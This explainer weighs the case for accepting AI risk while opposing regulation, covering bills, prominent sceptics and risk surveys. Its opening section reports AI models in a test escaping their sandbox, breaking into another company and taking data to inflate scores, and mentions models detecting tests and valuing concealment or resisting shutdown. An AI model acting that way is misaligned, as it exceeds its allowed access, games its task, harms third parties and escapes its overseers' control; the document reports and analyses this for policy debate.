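# Accepting AI Risk but Opposing Intervention: The Arguments, the Evidence and the Climate Precedent

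## What does it mean to accept AI risk but oppose intervention?

Many researchers, officials and company heads accept that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what governments should do. Some oppose most proposals to restrict how companies develop and release AI. They may think that the risk is small, that regulation would not reduce it, that regulation would cost too much or create dangers of its own, or that it is too early to act. This stance can be called response scepticism, which means accepting that a problem is real while doubting the proposed remedies. Intervention here means government action that requires, restricts or forbids something in AI development or release, from a disclosure rule to a ban.

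### Misalignment, misuse and loss of control

The danger at issue is mainly misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It had put them in an isolated environment with limited access to an internal service for downloading approved programs. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, so they broke in and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it.

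OpenAI's models broke into another firm, Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and they needed no malice to do it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor whom Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, said the agent had not "gone rogue" but had cheated at its task. OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security failure, but later attributed it, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

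Training can produce such behaviour in more than one way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct, because the feedback rewarded a stand-in for the real goal. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

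Misuse is a separate problem, in which people use an AI system to do harm. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by which party is the adversary. If a hacker gets an AI system to help attack a power grid, the adversary is the user. If a system gives its overseers persuasive answers that it knows to be wrong, the adversary is the system. If an agent overloads a transmission line because it did not know the line needed repair, neither the user nor the system is an adversary, and Shah and colleagues call this a mistake.

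The distinction matters for policy because the remedies differ. Keeping a model away from criminals doesn't stop it from misbehaving inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's did. The remedies can also conflict, because a system that reliably follows its user's instructions will follow a criminal's too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

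Some researchers' greatest fear is that misalignment will lead to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The fear arises because a system with an unintended goal will usually get further if nobody notices or stops it, so false reports, concealment and resistance to shutdown are useful for a wide range of goals. Testing may not reveal the problem in time, because models now regularly detect when they are being tested.

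The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do damage. Experts who find the scenario implausible deny that systems will ever be capable enough, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first. When the report appeared in February 2026, it judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause loss of control. That judgement already looks dated, because in July the OpenAI models kept up their attack over a weekend, taking thousands of actions and moving their infrastructure between online services to keep it running. The incident still doesn't meet the report's definition of loss of control, since the immediate damage was limited and OpenAI eventually stepped in.

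### From disclosure to a ban

Government responses to these risks vary widely in force, and disclosure is the mildest. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. Booth notes that this applies only if an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to destroy property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to reveal the Hugging Face break-in.

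The next steps up are outside audits, liability, licensing and limits on training. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 that between them cover all four:

- **Audits.** The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to verify what developers do, without binding federal safety standards.
- **Liability.** The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
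- **Licensing.** The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **Limits on training.** The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, make companies keep within bounds on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development.

All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models, so a real bill seldom sits on a single rung.

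The two strongest forms of intervention are a pause and a ban. A 2023 open letter, quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Sanders and Casar, combines both measures. It would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and permanently outlaw superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. The ban would reach further than its name suggests, because the bill's definition includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

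The order is rough. A liability rule with ruinous damages could deter more development than a lenient licence, and some proposals don't fit neatly anywhere in it, such as the shutdown mechanism that Senator John Kennedy wants developers to build into their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use a different measure in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. They had misuse in mind, and the responsibility criterion applies less to misalignment, where the restricted company built the harmful system.

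By this measure, they rate voluntary testing before release as mild and chip export controls as modest. They support transparency requirements and audits but oppose licensing and restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run or alter them. Supporting milder interventions while rejecting stronger ones is consistent, because interventions differ in their drawbacks and their chances of working.

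### What the position is not

Response sceptics can rate the danger of AI as high as any campaigner does and still expect a given law to fail. Their position is easy to confuse with denial. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) separates people who dismiss the dangers of AI from people who recognise them but doubt their extent, a distinction that concerns only the size of the risk.

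By contrast, an earlier survey also titled *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) counts as implicit deniers those who accept the science but fail "to translate their acceptance into action". On that definition, anyone who accepts the risk but opposes acting on it is a denier, whatever their reasons. Yampolskiy also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on "deflection", which is granting that the problem is real while arguing against trying to solve it. The label fits some people, but not those who want the problem solved by other means, such as technical research or better defences in hospitals and power grids, and who think that restrictions on developers would do little or make matters worse.

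A separate group of critics says that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Many of them want more regulation aimed at those harms. Supporters of the EU's AI Act, for instance, suggested that discrimination was a greater threat than extinction, according to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*.

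Someone can favour intervention and still dislike a particular law, as Michael Frank does in the same CSIS paper. He argues that existential risk deserves attention even if it is small and that AI needs guardrails, but he faults the AI Act for doing little about catastrophes while limiting the technology's benefits. Objections can also come from people who want stronger rules. When two members of Congress circulated a bipartisan draft in June 2026, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A vote against a bill is therefore weak evidence of a person's view of intervention in general.

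### An inequality with five layers

A simple inequality helps to locate the disagreement. Intervene if

(p × r − b) × L > C

where

- p is the chance of catastrophe over some period if the government does nothing;
- r is the share of that chance that the intervention would remove;
- b is the chance of catastrophe that the intervention itself would add;
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- C is the cost of the intervention, in the same units as L.

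Without intervention, the expected loss is p × L. With intervention, the chance of catastrophe becomes p − p × r + b, and society also bears C. Intervention is worthwhile when (p − p × r + b) × L + C is less than p × L, which rearranges to the inequality above.

Four of the five layers of the dispute correspond to terms in it, and the fifth is a question of when to apply it.

| Layer | Term | What an opponent of intervention may claim |
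|---|---|---|
| Size | p, L | Catastrophe is unlikely, or less severe than people fear |
| Tractability | r | The measure would remove little of the risk |
| Backfire | b | The measure would create new risk |
| Cost | C | The measure would sacrifice too much |
| Timing | now or later | Governments should wait until they know more |

People who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about a policy meant to reduce it. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and both think a licensing law would add 0.5 percentage points of new risk, perhaps by driving development to less careful countries. Anna expects the law to remove 20% of the original risk, or 1 percentage point, for a net cut of 0.5 points. Ben expects it to remove 5%, or 0.25 points, so he concludes that the law would raise the overall risk by 0.25 points.

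Anna should support the law only if it costs less than 0.5% of the loss. If the catastrophe would destroy $100 trillion, the law is worth up to $500 billion to her. Ben would reject the law even if it were free. Persuading him that the catastrophe would be worse than he had thought would only strengthen his objection, because L multiplies the whole bracket and his bracket is negative.

Other evidence could change Ben's mind. With p at 5% and b at 0.5%, the law reduces risk only if r exceeds 10%, so it would help them both to study whether licensing works. Ben could also come to support the law without thinking it any more effective, because at his r of 5%, it reduces risk once p exceeds 10%. The layers are separate questions, but how much one matters depends on the answer to another.

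Ben need not oppose every measure. He might expect a disclosure rule to remove only 2% of the risk and add none. The rule would then cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and he should accept it if it costs less than a thousandth of the loss. The values of r, b and C depend on the measure, so the inequality can only be applied to specific measures, not to "regulating AI" in general.

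The inequality describes a single moment, so timing has to be considered separately. An intervention may pass the test today and still be worth delaying if a year of research would show how to design it better and acting a year later would still be soon enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which policies made on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, while waiting may leave society exposed. In practice, the timing often depends on events. Senator Mark Warner said of Congress in September 2026, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc).

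### What the formula leaves out

The inequality adds up expected losses and ignores several other things people reasonably care about, including rights. A rule against publishing model parameters restricts what people may share, and some would object to it even if it lowered total expected losses. Encryption offers a precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back.

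Fairness is missing too, because C is a single total, regardless of who bears it. A pause might harm a patient who needs a new drug far more than it harms a wealthy shareholder. People in countries with no AI industry share the risk but have no say over it. L similarly treats a catastrophe that regulation causes as equal to one that it fails to prevent, though many people think governments bear more responsibility for the harm they cause.

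The formula also leaves out who should decide. Two people could agree on every number in the inequality and still disagree about whether the federal government or a state such as California should write the rules. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in force.

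## Who takes this position, and how much do they concede?

Computer scientists, free-market economists, policy writers and some members of the AI safety community oppose most proposals to restrict AI developers. The heads of AI companies belong less clearly in this group, because many of them now ask for intervention. All these people differ in how much risk they acknowledge, which measures they oppose and what they would do instead. Several have changed their views since 2023, so older quotations may not reflect what they think now.

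### Academics and free-market economists

Kapoor and Narayanan are among the best-known academic critics. In their Knight Institute essay, they treat catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they cover. They have since come to expect more of the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They think the most neglected remedy is resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm.

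John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, concedes only in general terms that AI could be dangerous. On a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, he ranked "unknown unknowns" well above cyberattacks and the other risks the host had listed, but he did not discuss misalignment. He said that early aircraft were dangerous too, and that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. He would deal with problems as they appear, and he opposes requiring companies to get approval before they release their models.

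Cato, a libertarian think tank, has published several versions of this view. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, accepts that there are risks to balance but thinks there are better solutions than shutting down innovation. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, rejects both doom and hype and calls for "iterative governance". Juan Londono, writing in the Washington Examiner, says that a light touch means avoiding rigid rules but doesn't require the government to do nothing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly opposed sweeping global controls in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), preferring informal standards and continuing cooperation.

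In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), Basharzad (2026) argues that governments should not intervene until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. The article is about jobs and productivity, so it doesn't show what Basharzad thinks about misalignment.

Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more explicit about the size of the risk. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), he puts the odds of an AI catastrophe "on the low side" and prefers to apply existing laws, sector by sector. He also doubts that a ban on self-improving AI could work without a clear definition. For example, it would need to be clear whether the ban covers a coding agent that improves a company's training software.

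A few writers who get grouped with these critics deny the risk. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* dismisses talk of an existential threat as "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compares it to failed predictions of famine. CSIS also published Frank's argument that existential risk deserves attention, so writers at the same think tank can disagree. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that AI might wipe out humanity by 2030, but he says that many other AI risks are real and has long called for more regulation. He disagrees with the campaigners about extinction and with the free-market economists about policy.

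### Safety researchers and policy writers

Some of the most detailed arguments against a pause come from people who take misalignment seriously. The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that stopping development would make AI less safe. In *AI is easy to control*, published later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), accepted that misuse and misalignment are dangers but thought governments would manage them poorly. All three essays predate the incidents of 2026, so their authors may think differently now.

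Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, that AI-assisted bioweapons research was "a real threat model, obviously". When Wiblin asked why he still opposed most regulation, Ball replied that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement and so bring about the outcome everyone feared. Ball opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed, but backed the later SB 53 after models gained new capabilities.

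Ball has also proposed rules of his own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who opt in. Certified developers get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should apply to large AI developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. By mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball welcomed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and was intrigued by the idea that competition regulators could promise not to treat a narrow agreement to slow down as a cartel.

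Dean Ball, who now leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, concedes more about misalignment than most people in this debate. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and says people are right to worry about superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control. He accepts that "a small but serious category of risks" requires collective action, which he wants to keep "as narrow and modest as possible". He regards concentrated power as the larger long-run danger. In a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, he opposed a ban on superintelligence against the physicist Max Tegmark. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers an October lecture in which he urged his audience not to accept that machines must end up running society. OpenAI has an obvious interest in light rules, although Ball writes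 in his own name and held much the same views before he joined.

The economist Tyler Cowen's position is less clear. In a 2023 post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he called existential risk from AI a distant possibility and favoured pressing ahead with AI. In July 2026 he signed a statement calling for AI "guardrails", but it concerned the economy, so we can't tell from it whether he has changed his mind about misalignment.

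### Company leaders

The people building frontier models often describe the danger in stronger terms than their critics do. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist calls AI an "alien mind" and hopes for a slowdown. The company also reported that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, summarises Amodei's view as being that AI is already misaligned enough to cause catastrophic damage but not yet capable enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

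These leaders do support some forms of intervention. Senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other laboratories have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reproduces their statement in his newsletter. OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules that include risk evaluations, transparency reports and outside audits. A commenter in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that these requirements depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state.

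Most of them decline to stop while their rivals continue. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much research as possible to AI, which will necessarily reduce human oversight, and concludes that governments should regulate the companies. Amodei has since announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

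The table sets out the positions, with dates where a view may be out of date.

| Holder | Risk granted | Intervention opposed | Preferred course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Misuse and accidents; catastrophic misalignment is speculative | Licensing, limits on open-weight models | Resilience, transparency, audits |
| Cochrane | Unknown dangers; misalignment not discussed | Approval before release, "steering" | Fix problems as they appear |
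| Cato writers (Huddleston, Frazier, Londono) | Some risks, but no imminent doom | Rigid rules | Light, adjustable rules |
| Thierer (2023) | Some serious risks | Sweeping global controls | Informal standards, cooperation |
| Basharzad (FEE) | Misalignment not discussed | Any new rules before clear economic harm | Let markets adapt |
| Lorica | Low chance of catastrophe | Bans without a clear definition | Existing law, sector by sector |
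| Belrose (2023) | Roughly 1% chance of AI takeover | A pause | Continued development and alignment research |
| Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) | Misuse and misalignment | Government control | Safety work outside government |
| Ball | Loss of control, misuse, concentrated power | Broad licensing, a ban on superintelligence | Transparency laws, private certification, narrow collective action |
| Cowen (2023) | Distant possibility of existential catastrophe | Halting development | Press ahead |
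| Amodei, Altman | Catastrophic misalignment | Few measures in principle; they resist stopping alone | Coordinated slowdown |
| *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* (CSIS) | **Denies the risk** | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### The economists who would not sign

A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how easily people confuse different kinds of AI risk. On 13 July, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a short statement titled "We Must Act Now". Its signers said that AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They named large-scale job losses as a possible risk and higher living standards as a possible gain. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions"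 that would steer AI towards complementing humans.

The organisers began with more than 200 signatures, 16 of them from Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the total was approaching 2,000. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed the broad support to the text being "tight and vague". The signatories included Paul Krugman on the left, and Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, as did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

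The statement was about the economy and did not mention misalignment. Even Bengio, who has warned about loss of control for years, limited his accompanying comment to economic change and the need for democratic choices about it.

The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign. He objected on his blog, Noahpinion, that the text named no policy, so his signature would lend support to whatever the organisers proposed later. He also thought that nobody could steer AI towards complementing workers, because inventors cannot foresee how businesses will use their inventions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and pay then boomed. Employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT. Yet Smith supported intervention on security in the same post, calling AI "a very severe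 security threat" and saying that "we must act on that".

Cochrane's refusal was more sweeping. He wrote on X that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and he said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. On the podcast he added that economists should first document a market failure, then show how regulation would fix it, and also consider how the regulation might fail. He thought the signers had done none of this.

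Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, wanted to sign the letter but felt he could not. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he accepts the letter's first sentence and would strengthen it, though he doubts that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. His main objection is to "upstream governance", which means building controls before anyone knows what the effects will be. He rewrote the last sentence to remove the word "steer" and call for the ability "to respond quickly and effectively" to problems. The economist David Henderson agreed with the first two paragraphs but also objected to "steer", because it sounded to him like government control.

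In the Stanford release, Korinek answered that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may allow only a few years. The refusers' evidence bears on that claim because employment figures measure job losses. But a stable employment rate is no evidence about misalignment, such as whether the next model will break out of its test environment. It would therefore be a mistake to count Smith among the response sceptics on misalignment, or to treat Cowen's signature as a sign that he has changed his mind.

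### Where policy stands in December 2026

Much of the regulation that these critics oppose is not yet federal law in the United States. The country instead has a mixture of state disclosure laws, voluntary promises and executive pressure. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that it amounted to compulsory licensing in practice. The administration had cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest frontier model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. According to Ball, nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The public has since regained access to Fable models.

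On 29 September, AI companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

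None of the three congressional proposals compared earlier is law. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, the lightest of them, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest and has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues, so even if it passed quickly, they would not take effect until well into 2028.

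The European Union's AI Act is binding, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties mainly concern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The delay is a victory for critics of regulation in general, but it has little bearing on misalignment in frontier models.

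American voters are more worried about AI than US law reflects. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view and only 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither figure measures support for a particular bill, and people who think AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs or scams. Some critics see popular feeling as a warning sign. Rikki Schlott, whom Cato quotes in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (Schlott 2026), is suspicious whenever everyone suddenly becomes passionate about an issue.

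### Real and rhetorical concessions

Someone can say that the risks are real and still argue as if they were not. One way to test whether the concession is more than rhetorical is to ask what finding or policy would change the speaker's conclusion. Ben, in the earlier example, passes this test because good evidence that licensing works could change his mind.

Ball does best on this test because he has already changed his position. He opposed one Californian bill, then supported a narrower one after he saw models gain new capabilities. Smith offers to consider signing the economists' statement if its organisers add specific policies. That is a real condition, but it concerns jobs, and he does not say in the same post what should be done about security.

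Cochrane also sets a condition for intervention, a market failure, and misalignment may already meet it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the harm fell on a company that had no part in the test. Economists call this an externality, a standard example of market failure. Cochrane could still reply that a regulator would do worse, or that liability law is enough, but he could no longer argue that there is no market failure. Basharzad concedes much less on catastrophic risk by requiring clear evidence of widespread economic harm, because that evidence might not appear until the catastrophe happens.

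Company leaders can name a policy they would accept, a slowdown that also binds their rivals. It is harder for them to say what result in their own laboratories would make them stop without waiting for anyone else.

Supporters of intervention should face the same test. The *Statement on Superintelligence* that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released in 2025 calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so. It therefore sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, though vague ones. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose is permanent, so no safety result would lift it without a new law. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) base their case on the summer's incidents, including a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of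 experiments that went wrong. If such incidents became rare under the voluntary commitments, their case for binding rules would weaken, and they should be able to say how rare the incidents would have to be to make those rules unnecessary.

McAfee similarly asks how many signers of the 2023 call for a six-month pause still think the pause would have been a good idea. After the call, companies trained far more powerful models, and no catastrophe followed. The signers can answer that they were worried about where the race was heading, and that the break-ins of 2026 support that worry. But they would then need to say how many years of stronger models without a catastrophe would count as evidence against it.

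## How large is the risk, and why do estimates differ so much?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from a fraction of 1% to well over 10%. They differ partly because people disagree about how AI will develop, and partly because researchers word their questions differently and survey different groups.

### The main estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They spent four months forecasting, arguing in teams and revising their answers. Even after this, the median AI expert thought AI about eight times as likely to cause human extinction by 2100 as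 the median superforecaster did.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and received 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer to the broadest question was 5% in both years, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the 2023 mean to 16%.

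| Study | Respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Same | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Same | 12% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
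| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Same, because humans cannot control AI, no date | 10% |

These figures predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended, and both groups underestimated the progress that followed. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the early forecasts in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI reached it in July 2025. The experts, who were the more worried group, came closer, but the institute found no clear link between participants' worry about long-run risks and the accuracy of their short-run forecasts.

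### Why the figures move

The AI Impacts answers are logically inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Adding a 100-year limit didn't change the median. Many respondents were probably expressing a general level of concern, which varied with the wording of the question.

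The format of the answer can affect estimates even more. The tournament's organisers also questioned college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction from AI was about 5% when they answered in percentages. Another group saw examples of rare events and then gave odds as "one in so many". Its median was below one in ten million.

The estimates also refer to different events. A future in which people live comfortably while AI systems make every important decision could count as a disaster in the AI Impacts surveys but not in the tournament, whose organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Public statements are vaguer still. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, a phrase that might include outcomes well short of extinction.

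The results also depend on who took part. About four in ten of the tournament's experts, but fewer than one in ten superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. The experts may have absorbed the movement's worries, or joined because they had already studied the problem. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and that record may be weak evidence of how well they can predict the rest of the century.

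The p in the inequality is the chance of catastrophe if the government does nothing. None of these figures quite measures that, because respondents account for any laws they expect. If someone says 1% because they expect governments to step in, their estimate is not a reason for governments to stay out.

Kapoor and Narayanan decline to give a number. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then settled the matter. Kapoor and Narayanan think no such measurement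 could settle the chance of nuclear war.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, the AI Futures Project doubts that the two cases differ so much. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also recalls early March 2020, when some commentators thought the prediction of a COVID pandemic rested on too many unproven assumptions to justify preparing for one.

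The AI Futures Project is right that governments can't avoid judging how large the risk is, because a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the remedy. But the estimates are weak, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue. The survey medians are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they give little reason to choose an estimate of 1% over one of 5%.

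### Arguments for a small risk

Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism rests partly on "speed limits" on how fast AI can spread. Before a new AI method has much effect, companies have to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let them learn by trial and error. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI's dangers come mainly from its deployment, so slow deployment should give people time to notice problems and fix them.

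The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals are cautious about official AI tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. More importantly, AI laboratories can use their own models for research immediately, with little regulation to slow them. An incident in 2026 strengthens this reply, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Slower adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented that attack.

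Kapoor and Narayanan also think "superintelligence" is a confused idea, because they deny that intelligence forms a single scale on which AI could rise far above people. They argue that the relevant measure is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained through tools. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they expect it to far outperform those people at few real-world tasks. For instance, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

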